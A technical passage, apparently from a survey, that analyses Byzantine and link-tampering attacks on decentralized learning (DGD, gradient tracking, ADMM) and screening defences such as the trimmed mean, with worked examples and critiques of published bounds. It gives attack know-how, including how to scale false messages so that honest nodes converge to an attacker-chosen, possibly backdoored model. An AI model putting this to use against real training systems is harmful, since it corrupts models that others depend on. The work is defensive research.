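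Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend this to nodes that are not neighbours of the attacker. Each node in their setting gives equal weight to itself and all its neighbours. A Byzantine node wants to add a vector $\hat{x}$ to the model of a node $\tau$ links away. It can do so in $\tau$ rounds by adding

$$\hat{x}\,\prod_{s=1}^{\tau}(|\mathcal{N}_s| + 1)$$

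to one message, where $|\mathcal{N}_s|$ is the number of neighbours of the $s$-th node on the shortest path, counting the target as the last. Each node on the way divides the addition by its number of neighbours plus one, and the product cancels these divisions in advance. The proof is by induction on $\tau$ and assumes a single path between the two nodes. With several equally short paths the contributions would add up, so the attacker could send less.

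The gradients can't affect this first arrival because each node on the path computes its gradient at the model it held before the falsehood reached it. The result therefore holds for any loss, convex or not. It also holds for a tampered link if the count starts at the link's receiver.

Guo and colleagues conclude that one node can arbitrarily alter the models of all nodes in the system, but their theorem supports a narrower claim. With a single message, the attacker can choose the shift at one target, and the network determines the shifts elsewhere. In the ring of 100 nodes with weights of $1/3$, shifting a node ten links away by 1 requires adding 59,049 to the message, which first shifts the attacker's immediate neighbours by 19,683. The theorem also covers only the round in which the shift reaches the target. With strongly convex losses, a one-off shift fades afterwards, whereas the constant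 in Proposition 4.3 holds the nodes permanently.

### A published bound that does not hold

A simple upper bound on the damage would be useful, and Emiola, Njilla and Enyioha (2021), in *On Distributed Optimization in the Presence of Malicious Agents*, offer one for attackers who add a vector $\epsilon$ to their own models before sending them. If all attackers add the same $\epsilon$, on a complete network, the bound is

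$$\|\bar{x}(k) - x^*\| \le \rho^{k/2}\,\|\bar{x}(0) - x^*\| + \sqrt{2}\,\|\epsilon\|, \qquad \rho = 2 - \frac{4\alpha\mu L}{\mu + L}.$$

Here $x^*$ is the optimum and $L$ is now the largest rate at which the gradient changes. The bound would mean that the final error is at most about 1.41 times the size of the attack.

The proof does not establish this. Its single-round inequality adds $2\|\epsilon\|^2$ to the squared error. Applying it $k$ times should give $2\|\epsilon\|^2(1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{k-1})$, but Emiola and colleagues keep only the first term. With the full sum, the factor $\sqrt{2}$ becomes $\sqrt{2/(1-\rho)}$. For the values in their numerical test, $\mu = L = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the factor is 3.16 instead of 1.41.

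The proof also has a more basic problem, which restoring the sum would not fix. The update it analyses does not include the attack. The proof defines the attackers' goal as $x^* + \epsilon$ and then tracks how far the *honest* update is from that goal, so $\epsilon$ changes the reference point but never affects the models. One step also requires the average to stay below the optimum. For attackers who each choose their own vector, the lemma as printed even assumes that a distance is negative.

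A calculation with the paper's test loss, $\tfrac12 x^\top x$, confirms that the bound can fail. If nine of the ten nodes add the same constant $\epsilon$ in every round, the average follows $\bar{x}(k+1) = 0.4\,\bar{x}(k) + 0.9\,\epsilon$ and settles at $1.5\,\epsilon$, just outside the bound. The failure can be much worse at smaller steps, which the step-size conditions exclude. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the same attack would end at $9\,\epsilon$, but with $\mu = L = 1$ the conditions require a step above 0.5. If $L$ is more than about 5.8 times $\mu$, no step satisfies them.

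The qualitative claim that the error grows with the size of the attack is right for additive attacks. In the paper's simulations, which drew the entries of $\epsilon$ at random between 0 and 1, the error also rose with the number of attackers.

### Models with many parameters

For a model with many parameters, $c$ is a vector, and how far the nodes end from the optimum toward $c$ may differ by direction. If all nodes have quadratic losses with the same curvatures, the earlier calculation applies in each direction separately, with $\alpha$ multiplied by the curvature there. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the attacker's vector has a weight of 40% where the curvature is 1 and 98.5% where it is 0.01. The final model is therefore generally not on the straight line from the optimum to $c$. It ends near $c$ in the directions that the data determine weakly and stays closer to the optimum in the others.

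With nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks, this algebra holds only for small shifts away from a minimum, over which the curvature barely changes. A distant $c$ can pull the models through regions with quite different curvature, and the gradients may balance the false message at several points. The point the models reach then depends on where they started.

When the steps shrink, the proof's conclusion extends to nonconvex losses with bounded gradients. Sundaram and Gharesifard assume convex losses throughout, but the part of their lemma that the proof needs uses only the bound on the gradients. Neural networks do not generally have such a bound, but clipping, a common practice that caps the size of each gradient, would supply one. The attacker could then choose a complete working model as $c$, including one with a hidden defect, and the honest nodes would converge to it.

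Proposition 4.3 asks nothing of the attacker's position except a path to every node, but real training stops after a limited number of rounds, and then position matters. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, score a set $B$ of attackers who add a constant bias to their messages by

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i \in H}\sum_{j \in B}\,[W^t]_{ij},$$

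where $H$ is the set of honest nodes and $T$ the number of rounds. The score adds up the weight that flows from attackers to honest nodes and ignores the gradients entirely. Because $W$ is doubly stochastic, the total weight flowing out of each attacker is the same everywhere. Good positions are therefore those from which little of it returns to the attackers themselves.

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the score by training a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, in runs with 50 nodes, five attackers and 30 rounds. On a ring of tightly connected groups, ranking four attacker placements by score gave the same order as ranking them by how far the honest models drifted. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, attackers at the best-scoring positions reduced the honest nodes' accuracy by 20.5 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for attackers at random positions. The linear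 theory thus predicted which positions were most harmful even for a nonconvex loss, although it could not predict where the models would end up.

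## Can smaller steps, more averaging or another optimizer prevent the failure?

When training without tampering ends too far from the optimum, engineers usually take smaller steps, average more often, or switch to a method without DGD's leftover error. These remedies were designed for true messages. A simple way to test them under tampering is to reuse the constant offset from earlier, which adds 4 to every message from node 4 to node 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this offset moved the network average from 3 to 5.5.

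### Smaller steps

Under this offset the average settles $0.25/\alpha$ too high, so a step ten times smaller makes the error ten times larger.

| Step size $\alpha$ | Deviation of the average under attack | Largest error of any node, no attack | Largest error of any node under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 250 | 0.003 | 250.7 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.03 | 25.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.3 |
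| 0.8 | 0.31 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

A short run can hide most of this. After ten rounds, the deviation is 1.6 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and only 2.4 with $\alpha = 0.01$, although the latter eventually approaches 25.

Larger steps reduce the harm, but they also tie each node more closely to its own data. The best compromise for the worst-off node is a step of about 0.4, which leaves node 4 at 4.3, better than the 6 it would reach by training alone. But this step is best only for an offset of 4, and a defender doesn't know the offset in advance. An offset of 40 would make every deviation in the second column ten times larger.

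Shrinking steps do worse than any constant step. Let $\alpha_k = 1/(k+1)$, with $k$ counted from 0. These steps satisfy both of the usual conditions for exact convergence, and in honest training they put the average on 3 after a single round. Under the attack, the deviation follows

$$d(k+1) = \frac{k}{k+1}\,d(k) + 0.25.$$

Multiplying by $k+1$ turns this into a plain sum, $k\,d(k) = 0.25\,(1 + 2 + \dots + k)$, and so

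$$d(k) = 0.125\,(k+1).$$

The average is 12.6 too high after 100 rounds and 125 too high after 1,000, and it keeps rising indefinitely. Steps that shrink more slowly delay this rise but don't prevent it. With $\alpha_k = (k+1)^{-0.6}$, the average is off by about 15 after 1,000 rounds.

A recent theorem contains the same effect. Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, study mobile devices that rate their neighbours and average only with those they trust. They bound the squared gradient of the average loss at the network average, averaged over all rounds. If the screening is imperfect, their bound contains the extra terms

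$$\frac{48L^2}{p^2}\,\rho^2 + \left(\frac{8}{\alpha^2} + \frac{4L}{\alpha}\right)\rho^2.$$

Here $L$ is the largest rate at which the gradients change, and $p$ measures how much disagreement one round of mixing removes ($p = 1$ means all of it). The drift $\rho$ is the most that faulty screening can move the models in one round. One part of it is the weight that honest nodes still give to Byzantine nodes, multiplied by the largest message those nodes can send. The other part is the error from mixing the honest models with the wrong weights.

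For small steps, the dominant term is of order $\rho^2/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the step size (written $\eta$ in the paper). Vaishnav and colleagues, like Larsson and Michelusi, note that the step size does not scale down errors in the messages. They conclude that robust decentralized training needs a minimum step size, because otherwise the drift would eventually outweigh the gradients.

In the example, with $\alpha = 0.01$ and a drift of 0.25 in the average, the squared gradient settles at $(0.25/0.01)^2 = 625$, while the dominant term of the bound is 5,000. The bound is eight times the actual value here, but it scales correctly with the step size.

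A floor on the step is hard to apply because the same theorem also caps the step at $p/(24L)$. On the ring of 100 nodes from earlier, $p$ is about 0.0026, so with $L = 1$ the step may not exceed 0.00011. The drift term is then more than 600 million times $\rho^2$. The theorem also assumes that the models stay within a fixed distance of the origin, so the actual harm stays finite even where the bound does not. The paper's experiments do not test the penalty, because the screening removed every Byzantine message and left no drift from that source.

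### More averaging between steps

On a sparse network, one round of averaging leaves most of the disagreement, so a natural remedy is to average several times before each gradient step. On the ring, ten rounds per step reduce the factor $1/(1-\beta)$ in the disagreement bound from about 760 to 76.

Every extra averaging round also gives the attacker another message to falsify. With ten rounds per gradient step, the deviation in the four-node example follows $d(k+1) = 0.9\,d(k) + 2.5$ and settles at 25 instead of 2.5. The extra rounds don't help honest training in this example, because one round already removes all disagreement. The deviation would stay at 2.5 if the attacker could falsify only one message per gradient step, but an attacker on the link can falsify a message in every round. RESIST, by Fang and colleagues, does average repeatedly, but it screens the messages in every round.

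Communicating less often has the opposite effect. If each node takes ten gradient steps between exchanges, the average is only 0.13 too high just before the next exchange, but by then each node has moved 65% of the way back to its own reading. The nodes lose agreement, much as they do with a larger step.

### A denser network

Each message gets less weight when a node has more neighbours. If all 100 nodes of the ring were linked to one another, each message would have a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/3. The offset of 4 on one link would then leave the receiver 0.04 away from its honest value instead of 3.5, and move the network average by 0.004 instead of 0.13.

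This protection depends on the falsification being limited in size and on the number of attacked links staying fixed as links are added. An attacker who adds 133 instead of 4 moves the dense network's average by the same 0.13. An attacker who controls a fixed share of all links does not lose influence as the network becomes denser.

A denser network can increase the harm a Byzantine node does, since each new link gives the node another receiver. If one of the 100 nodes adds 4 to everything it sends, the average moves by 0.27 on the ring and by 0.40 in the fully connected network.

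Published advice on density is mixed for much the same reason. In a numerical test, Anand and Bastianello compared a ring, a star and a complete network of ten nodes over 100 random sets of losses, with a limit on the attacker's total energy. The complete network had the smallest lower bound on the harm, but its upper bound was almost the same as the ring's. Li, Kailkhura and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Decentralized Learning Using ADMM with Unreliable Agents*, recommend the opposite for a different training method. Their error bounds are smaller for less connected networks, which they attribute to errors spreading less. Such networks also converge more slowly when there are no errors. Neither result concerns a single tampered link, where the dilution is clearest.

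### Less weight on neighbours

Kar and Moura dealt with channel noise by shrinking the weight on received messages over time. Their proof allows noise that depends on the nodes' current values, and part of it may even grow with them, but its mean must be zero whatever those values are. An attacker can violate this condition.

Suppose the nodes in the example only average, without gradients, and each gives every neighbour the weight $\gamma_k = 1/(4(k+1))$. Random additions with mean zero and standard deviation 4 on the attacked link displace the average by only about 0.32 in total, however long the nodes run, because the squared weights have a finite sum. A constant addition of 4 displaces it by the sum of the weights, which is 1.9 after 1,000 rounds, 3.6 after a million, and grows without limit. The weights can't shrink fast enough to prevent this, because honest nodes reach agreement only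 if the sum is infinite.

With gradients, let each neighbour have a constant weight $\gamma$ and the node itself $1 - 3\gamma$. The attack now leaves the average $\gamma/\alpha$ too high, while the honest gap of node $i$ becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{4\gamma + \alpha}\,(a_i - 3).$$

The deviation caused by a constant offset depends only on the ratio $\gamma/\alpha$. Reducing $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 0.025 at $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers this deviation from 2.5 to 0.25, but node 4 would then stop at 4.5 even without an attack. Reducing both $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ by a factor of 100 from their original values lowers the typical error from zero-mean noise from 0.57 to 0.06, but the error from the constant offset remains exactly 2.5.

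### Gradient tracking

Gradient tracking removes the gap that DGD with a constant step leaves between each node and the optimum. Each node keeps a second variable, the tracker $y_i$, which estimates the average gradient of the whole network, and it exchanges this tracker along with its model:

$$x_i(k+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k) - \alpha\,y_i(k),$$

$$y_i(k+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j(k) + \nabla f_i(x_i(k+1)) - \nabla f_i(x_i(k)).$$

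Each node's tracker starts at that node's own gradient. If $W$ is doubly stochastic, mixing leaves the average tracker unchanged, and the last two terms add the change in the average gradient. The average tracker therefore equals the average gradient in every round. In the four-node example, all nodes now converge to exactly 3.

Suppose the attacker adds 4 to one tracker message from node 4 to node 1, just once. Node 1's tracker rises by 1 and the average tracker by 0.25. From then on,

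$$\bar{y}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_i(x_i(k)) + 0.25,$$

because later rounds only add changes in the gradient and never compare the tracker with the gradient itself. Training stops when the trackers reach zero, which happens when the average gradient is $-0.25$. All four nodes end at 2.75 and stay there, whatever the step size. They agree perfectly, so nothing in their models suggests that anything went wrong. In DGD, the effect of a single falsified message fades.

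Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, prove this in general. If $s(k)$ is the gap between the average tracker and the average gradient, and $\bar{e}_y(k)$ is the average error that false tracker messages inject, then

$$s(k+1) = s(k) + \bar{e}_y(k).$$

They call this "pure accumulation with no contraction". If the attacker adds 4 to the tracker message in every round, $s$ grows by 0.25 a round, and the network average moves toward a point that keeps moving away. After $k$ rounds, the average in the example is off by $2.5\,(1 - 0.9^k) - 0.25k$, which is $-22.5$ at round 100. DGD would have settled under the same kind of attack.

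Researchers had already found this weakness while studying channel noise. In *A Robust Gradient Tracking Method for Distributed Optimization over Directed Networks*, Pu (2020) examines push-pull, a form of gradient tracking for networks with one-way links. Push-pull mixes the models with row-stochastic weights and the trackers with weights that sum to 1 over each sender's receivers. The tracker weights preserve the sum of the trackers, including any noise in it, so the variance of the tracking error grows without limit. Pu also notes that a wrong starting value for the trackers has the same lasting effect as noise. *Distributed Dual Gradient Tracking for Economic Dispatch in Power Systems* (2021) derives the same noise accumulation for a method that divides electricity demand among generators.

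In the example, zero-mean noise with standard deviation 4 on the attacked tracker link would typically leave the average off by 2.3 after 100 rounds and by 7.8 after 1,000. The same noise on a model message in DGD causes a typical error of 0.57, however long training runs. Noise in the gradients themselves is much less of a problem for push-pull because, as Pu points out, the trackers then sum to the latest noisy gradients, so noise from earlier rounds does not accumulate.

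### Repairing the tracker

In Pu's remedy, nodes exchange the running total of all past gradients instead of the current estimate. Each node uses the change in its total between rounds as its estimate of the average gradient. A false addition stays in the total, but it affects the change only in the round when it arrives. Pu proves that, with a constant step and zero-mean noise of bounded variance, the models approach a neighbourhood of the optimum geometrically in expectation.

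The table shows how the three methods perform in the example when the attacker adds 4 on the link from node 4 to node 1. The second message is the tracker in gradient tracking and the running total in Pu's method.

| False messages | DGD | Gradient tracking | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model message | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One second message | – | 2.75 | 3 |
| Every model message | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
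| Every second message | – | falls without limit | 2.75 |

*Final network average, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and full mixing.*

The running total thus repairs the tracker but doesn't protect the models. Pu's method also has a factor that reduces the influence of received models, and this works better here than in DGD because the honest nodes still reach the exact optimum. With a factor of 0.1, the average ends at 3.25 instead of 5.5. But node 1 ends at 4, and an even smaller factor would still leave it at least 0.75 too high. The attacker can also cancel the improvement in the average by adding 40 instead of 4.

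*A Variance-Reduced Aggregation Based Gradient Tracking method for Distributed Optimization* (2023) describes a later refinement of these methods by Wang and Başar, which combines running totals with factors that decay over time. The noise it covers comes from poor channels, compressed messages or deliberate masking for privacy, not from an attacker trying to steer the result.

Work on deliberate attacks is less encouraging. *Fast Distributed Optimization over Directed Graphs under Malicious Attacks using Trust* (2024) notes that standard gradient tracking assumes fully cooperative nodes, and adds trust scores for neighbours to make push-pull resilient. A later version of Anand and Bastianello's paper, written with Gallo in 2025, studies Wang and Elia's noise-robust form of gradient tracking instead of DGD and derives conditions under which undetectable attacks can do unlimited harm.

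Dezhboro and colleagues instead use a leak, which removes a fraction $\ell$ of the tracker's accumulated error each round. They also clip every incoming message to within a fixed distance of the receiver's own value, and the leak would not be enough without this limit. The error that remains in the tracked gradient depends on the largest clipped disturbance times $(1-\ell)/\ell$. With a leak of 0.1, this factor is 9, so a persistent shift of 0.25 a round could still leave an error of 2.25. A larger leak removes errors faster, but the convergence proof then requires a smaller step.

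### ADMM

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) takes a different route to the exact optimum. In each round, a node minimises its own loss plus a penalty for differing from its neighbours. It also keeps a running total of past disagreements, the multiplier $\lambda_i$:

$$\lambda_i(k+1) = \lambda_i(k) + c \sum_{j} \bigl(x_i(k+1) - x_j(k+1)\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the node's neighbours and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. In honest training the multipliers always sum to zero. When the nodes agree and stop moving, each multiplier cancels that node's local gradient, so the gradients sum to zero as well.

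Li and colleagues study what happens when some nodes add arbitrary errors to their models. For convex losses, their bounds show past errors accumulating in the current state. For strongly convex losses with gradients that change at a limited rate, they prove that

$$\|z(k) - z^*\|^2 \le B^k A + C\sum_{s=1}^{k} B^{\,k-s}\,\|e(s)\|^2,$$

where $z(k)$ is the list of models including their errors, $z^*$ is the optimum, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the starting point, the network and the losses. If $B$ is below 1, errors of limited size leave the models in a neighbourhood of the optimum. Errors that shrink fast enough allow exact convergence.

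Li and colleagues add that the algorithm "will not converge at all" if $B$ exceeds 1, but this does not follow from an upper bound. The four-node example does not meet their condition for keeping $B$ below 1, yet ADMM is a stable linear system there, so bounded errors at the nodes can do only bounded harm.

The experiments used ten nodes, three of which added random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. In a regression with three parameters, ADMM quickly reached the optimum when no errors were added. When the errors had a mean of 0.5 or 1, it stopped in a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depended on that mean. In a second test, the nodes learned to separate two classes of points, and the unreliable nodes led them to a wrong boundary.

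Tampering with a link can do more damage than this analysis suggests. In Li and colleagues' model, an unreliable node uses the same false value that it sends to its neighbours, so the errors cancel in the sum of the multipliers. On a tampered link, only the receiver uses the false value. If the attacker adds 4 to one message from node 4 to node 1 and $c = 0.25$, node 1's multiplier falls by 1 and nothing offsets the change. The multipliers then permanently sum to $-1$, so the gradients have to sum to 1 and all four nodes end at 3.25. If the attacker repeats the addition in every round, the average never settles and eventually climbs by 0.25 a round.

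## What happens to plain averaging in experiments?

Plain averaging also fails on real models with thousands of parameters. In several published experiments, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. Most of these experiments used Byzantine nodes, but the RESIST experiments kept all nodes honest and tampered with the links between them.

### One tampered link among 1,200

Fang and colleagues compared DGD with RESIST, their screened variant, on random networks of 50 nodes. In the DGD runs, each pair of nodes had a 50% chance of being connected, which gives about 610 connections, or roughly 1,200 one-way links. One task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST with a linear classifier, whose loss is strongly convex. The other was to sort small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories with a convolutional neural network. Each node held a random share of the training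 images. On an attacked link, the attacker replaced the whole message with numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 0.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging rounds per gradient step | 10 | 5 |
| DGD, no attack | 88.16% | 59.24% |
| DGD, one attacked link | sharp fall, no figure given | substantial fall, no figure given |
| Accuracy lost by RESIST, four attacked links | about 0.7 points | about 0.6 points |

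Fang and colleagues report that under attack, DGD's accuracy deteriorated sharply on MNIST and its training failed to converge on CIFAR-10, but the paper's text does not give the exact accuracies. They did not test DGD with more than one attacked link.

The losses for RESIST are differences between screened runs with and without an attack. A single attacked link lowered RESIST's score on CIFAR-10 by about 0.3 points. On MNIST, its score was about 1.1 points lower with eight attacked links than with two, although the runs with eight also used a denser network.

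A rough calculation shows how one attacked link could ruin the CIFAR-10 run. Each node has about 25 neighbours, so with equal averaging weights the link replaces about 0.4% of the network average with false values over five averaging rounds. These values average −0.5, while a neural network's weights are usually close to zero, so the attack lowers the average of every weight by about 0.002 per gradient step. The nodes used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each step so that a weight rarely moves by more than the learning rate, however large its gradient. If the learning rate was 0.001, a common default, these steps would be too small to cancel the shift. Bounded gradients caused the same problem earlier with the losses $|x - a_i|$.

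The algebra is less clear for MNIST. The ten averaging rounds replace about 0.8% of the network average per gradient step. But with the usual form of this classifier, predictions depend only on the differences between the ten classes' weights, so lowering all the weights equally doesn't change the predictions. If the attacker draws new numbers every round, the random part largely averages out too. The remaining effect is mainly to shrink the differences between classes. This should reduce accuracy somewhat, but a collapse would be surprising unless the gradient steps were very small. It is hard to say whether theory and experiment disagree without an accuracy figure for the attacked run.

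### How demanding was the test?

The DGD baseline on MNIST was more exposed to tampering than ordinary DGD, because an attacker on one link could falsify ten messages per gradient step. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much damage the same attacker would do if DGD used a single averaging round per step.

RESIST, by contrast, had an easy test. Its attack budget $b$ is a limit per node, so with $b = 4$ and 50 nodes it should withstand up to 200 false messages per round. But in the experiments, Fang and colleagues attacked only $b$ links in the whole network, which is 2% of that limit. If four links are drawn at random, they have a nearly 90% chance of leading to four different nodes, in which case no node would receive more than one false message per round.

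In most runs the attacked links also stayed the same throughout, so the experiments provide little evidence about an attacker who keeps switching links.

The other screened runs show that averaging several times per gradient step and shrinking the step size, which both make plain DGD more vulnerable, need not be harmful once nodes screen their messages. With one attacked link on CIFAR-10, two or five averaging rounds per gradient step gave better accuracy than one. Eight rounds slowed training but still ended with higher accuracy than one. In networks of 100 nodes with ten attacked links, training on MNIST began to oscillate after about 7,000 rounds with ten averaging rounds per step, and using twenty restored stability. Steps that shrank like $1/t$ ended about as accurate as a well-chosen constant step, whereas in plain DGD shrinking steps let the attacker take control.

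### Byzantine nodes that send random vectors

Older experiments with Byzantine nodes give figures for averaging under attack. In *BRIDGE*, Yang and Bajwa (2019) tested a version of DGD that uses the trimmed mean, a rule that drops the most extreme values. Bajwa also co-wrote the RESIST paper, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

Yang and Bajwa trained a linear classifier on MNIST with 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, and half of all node pairs connected. They also trained a small convolutional network with ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, and only 500 images per node. The Byzantine nodes sent new random vectors in every round.

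| Method | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| Each node training alone | 84.3% | 92.3% |
| Averaging, under attack | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Trimmed mean, under attack | 89.3% | 95.8% |

An accuracy of 10.3% is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. A node would have done far better training alone than joining in unscreened averaging. The honest nodes also failed to agree with one another.

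The false vectors did not have to be large. In the neural-network test, they came from the same distribution as the initial random weights. Yang and Bajwa note that when training runs through a central server, attackers usually need to control a sizeable share of the nodes or send much larger values before the damage becomes obvious. They attribute the difference to the averaging between nodes, which spreads the bias to honest models.

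The result for the linear classifier fits the algebra well. About five of each node's fifty neighbours were Byzantine, so roughly a tenth of the weight in every average went to random numbers. Only about a tenth of a gradient step's contribution remained 22 rounds later. In the method's theory, step sizes also shrink like $1/t$, so each new contribution is smaller, while the random vectors stay the same size. The trained model is therefore little more than an average of recent noise.

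A later version of *BRIDGE*, with Fang as an additional author, repeated the comparison on 50 nodes. DGD failed with two Byzantine nodes and did worse with four, as expected if the injected error grows with the weight on false messages.

That version also tested data that differed strongly between nodes, with all the images of each digit on five nodes. Four Byzantine nodes lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by about 9 points in this test. In a similar RESIST test, four attacked links lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the data lost with the Byzantine nodes, which can include most examples of one digit.

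### The same collapse on newer tasks

In 2026 Vaishnav and colleagues tested plain averaging on readings from motion sensors worn or carried by people. They used two datasets, UCI HAR, which covers six activities such as walking and sitting, and PAMAP2, which covers twelve. The network had 100 devices with unequal mixes of activities. Between 10 and 80 of the devices were Byzantine and sent models corrupted by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. They also misreported their neighbours, but plain averaging doesn't use that information, so only the noise could affect it.

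| | UCI HAR | PAMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Plain averaging | at most 22% | 6.4% to 9.5% |
| Training alone | about 92% | 82% to 87% |
| Screening by Vaishnav and colleagues | at least 86.2% | at least 82.9% |

Plain averaging failed both when every device was permanently connected to every other and when the devices moved and their connections changed. In a smaller test with ten nodes on real cloud machines, its accuracy also ended up no better than guessing.

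Vaishnav and colleagues conclude that even a single noisy model in the average destroys learning. Their main runs always had at least ten Byzantine nodes, so they did not test this directly, but a calculation supports it for the fully connected network. If each model makes up 1/100 of the average, one noisy model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each parameter, and ten independent ones add about 0.32, while the weights in a network of this kind typically start at a few hundredths.

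Noise this strong is easy to detect, so the experiment is a better test of averaging than of screening. Even so, the screening results are weaker than Vaishnav and colleagues claim. They say their method beats training alone at every share of Byzantine nodes, but in their own UCI HAR results it scored 88.0% to 90.7% when 40% to 60% of the nodes were Byzantine, compared with about 92% for devices that ignored their neighbours and trained alone.

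### A study that tested averaging only without attackers

In their 2020 experiments, Guo and colleagues ran plain averaging only without attackers, as a reference for the screened methods, so the results do not show how an attack affects it. The nodes shared 40% of the possible connections and trained a neural network on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The attack tests used 30 honest nodes, with Byzantine nodes making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. They measured the accuracy of the worst honest node, which is stricter than the average used in the RESIST experiments.

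The trimmed mean from BRIDGE did much worse here than in Yang and Bajwa's tests. Against messages crafted to resemble honest ones, it failed to converge on CIFAR-10 even with 10% Byzantine nodes. It also trained poorly on CIFAR-10 when there were no attackers, so the attack cannot be the only cause. UBAR, Guo and colleagues' own method, keeps the neighbours whose models are closest to the node's own and then drops those that fit its data worse. It produced a working model under every attack they tried.

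UBAR did worse in later tests. In the experiments of Vaishnav and colleagues, its accuracy on PAMAP2 averaged 39.5% with half the nodes Byzantine, varying widely between runs, and was no better than guessing with 70% or 80% Byzantine. These experiments used different data from the 2020 tests and added changing connections and false claims about neighbours, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

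Guo and colleagues also timed the methods on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging took 0.05 seconds per round to combine the models, compared with 0.43 seconds for the trimmed mean and 0.55 for UBAR. The slowest method, Bulyan, took more than 16 seconds.

### Which attacks hurt averaging least?

None of these studies compares different kinds of false message under plain averaging, so we have to rank them using the algebra. On a given link, the error is proportional to the difference between the false message and the true one. Flipping the sign of a message makes this difference twice as large as replacing the message with zeros does. In the four-node example, sending zeros on the link from node 4 to node 1 would lower the network average from 3 to 1.70, and flipping the signs would lower it to 1.09.

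The random numbers used in the RESIST experiments are far more harmful to a typical neural network than zeros are. For a weight of 0.05, they are off by about 0.6, roughly twelve times the error of a zero. Zeros should therefore hurt plain averaging the least of these three attacks. Poisoned training labels, against which averaging does well, can be milder still because $\alpha$ scales down the gradient step through which they act.

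Screened training nearly reverses the order, since a value far from all the others is easy to discard. Fang and colleagues tested RESIST on CIFAR-10 against random numbers, zeros, flipped signs and updates computed from shuffled labels. Final accuracy differed by up to about 6 points between attacks, and zeros and flipped signs tended to do more damage than random numbers. The 0.6-point loss reported for four attacked links is therefore a poor guide to the damage a more careful attacker could do.

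An experiment with a different screening rule shows how much harm less conspicuous messages can do. In *Screen Before You Fetch*, Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that accepts a neighbour's model only if it lies within a certain distance of the receiver's own. They trained 50 nodes, 30% of them Byzantine, to recognise 47 classes of handwritten characters. The filter rejected false models that lay 5% beyond the permitted distance, and the test error was 29%. It accepted false models at 80% of that distance, and the error rose to 91%.

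In that last case the filter let every false model through, so the nodes were in effect doing plain averaging, with half the weight on their own model. The false models were not extreme. Their distance from the receiver's model was about 1.6 times that model's length at the start of training and about 0.6 times at the end.

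## How does screening stop the error from building up?

Screening changes the averaging step but not the gradient step. A node doesn't have to identify the false messages, and some false values may remain. Under the best-studied rule, the trimmed mean, any false value that remains lies between two true ones, so it can't move the average far.

### The trimmed mean

A node with attack budget $b$ goes through the model one parameter at a time. In the version that Fang and colleagues use for RESIST, it takes these steps for each parameter:

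1. It collects the parameter's value from every neighbour's message.
2. It drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest of these values.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own, all with equal weight.

In every round, a node with $m$ neighbours drops the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest of their values, even when nobody is attacking, because false values could be too high or too low. It gives each of the remaining $m-2b$ values a weight of $1/(m-2b+1)$. It always keeps its own value, which isn't sent over a link and so can't be tampered with in transit.

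Sundaram and Gharesifard use a variant that can drop fewer values. Each node drops at most $b$ values above its own and at most $b$ below it, so a node whose own value is the lowest drops nothing from the bottom.

### Why a surviving false value lies between two true ones

Take one parameter and a node with at least $2b+1$ neighbours, and let at most $b$ of the incoming values be false. Suppose a false value $v$ survives the trimming. The $b$ values that the node dropped from the top are all at least as large as $v$. They can't all be false, since together with $v$ that would make $b+1$ false values. At least one of them, $u$, is therefore true. In the same way, at least one of the values dropped from the bottom, $l$, is true. So $l \le v \le u$, and

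$$v = \theta\, l + (1-\theta)\,u$$

for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

If $v$ had weight $w$ in the average, moving $\theta w$ of that weight to $l$ and the remaining $(1-\theta)w$ to $u$ would give the same result. Repeating this for every false value that survives screening turns the update into a weighted average of true values alone. The node can't calculate these weights, because it doesn't know which values are false, but the analysis only needs them to exist.

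This idea underlies Sundaram and Gharesifard's Proposition 5.1, which concerns adversarial nodes, and Lemma 3.4 of Fang and colleagues, which concerns links. The argument depends only on the number of false values that reach one node in one round. It therefore holds whether the sender transmitted a false value or someone altered the message on the way, and even if the attacker was on a different link in the previous round.

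The new weights also can't become too lopsided. Sundaram and Gharesifard match each false survivor with its own pair of dropped true values, one of which must receive at least half of the survivor's weight, so at least $m-2b$ neighbours keep at least half of the smallest weight the rule allows. This lets screened averaging still spread information.

With many parameters, the result holds for each parameter separately, so each stays within the range of the true values, but it does not hold for the model as a whole. Suppose $b=1$ and three neighbours send the true models $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Screening leaves 0 in every position, but $(0,0,0)$ is not a weighted average of the three models, because the entries of any such average sum to 1.

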